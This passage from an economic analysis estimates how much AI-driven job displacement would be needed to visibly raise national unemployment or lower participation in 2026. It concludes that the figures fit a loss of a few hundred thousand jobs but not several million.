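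### How large would an AI effect have to be to show up?

There could still be a smaller effect that doesn't show in the national figures. The flow formula gives a rough idea of how large it could be. The number of extra unemployed people is the number displaced each month multiplied by how many months they search for work, normally a little under three.

If AI displaced 1% of workers a year, 136,000 people would lose their jobs every month. If they took the usual time to find work, about 390,000 displaced workers would be unemployed at any time, raising the unemployment rate by 0.2 percentage points. The table shows how the result changes if AI displaces more people or if they need ten months to find work, perhaps because their old occupation is shrinking.

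| Workers displaced by AI each year | Number | Rise in unemployment rate, normal search | Rise in unemployment rate, ten-month search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8 million | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 1.6 million | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 2% | 3.3 million | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 1.1 points | 4.0 points |

The unemployment rate fell by 0.4 points between December 2025 and November 2026 for reasons other than AI, so AI would have to raise it by about half a point for the effect to stand out. If displaced workers found new jobs at the normal speed, AI would have to displace over three million a year to do that, more than the 2.5 million a year who lost jobs for all reasons in the latest survey of displaced workers. If workers displaced by AI took ten months to find work, fewer than 1.1 million a year would be enough.

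An effect on participation would be even harder to see. If AI displaced 1.6 million people a year, about 130,000 of them (8%) would give up looking for work in Levy Yeyati's slow transition and about 430,000 (26%) in the fast one. That would lower the participation rate by 0.05 or 0.15 percentage points a year, while ageing alone lowers it by about 0.24 points.

Monthly surveys are too imprecise to detect effects of that size quickly. The lower estimate, 240,000 fewer young people in work, is well below the 650,000 needed for a monthly change in the household survey to be significant. Even 1.4 million fewer would lower the national employment rate by only 0.5 points over three and a half years.

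The national figures for 2026 are therefore compatible with a loss of a few hundred thousand jobs to AI. They are much harder to reconcile with a net loss of several million, because something else would have had to create nearly as many jobs at the same time.
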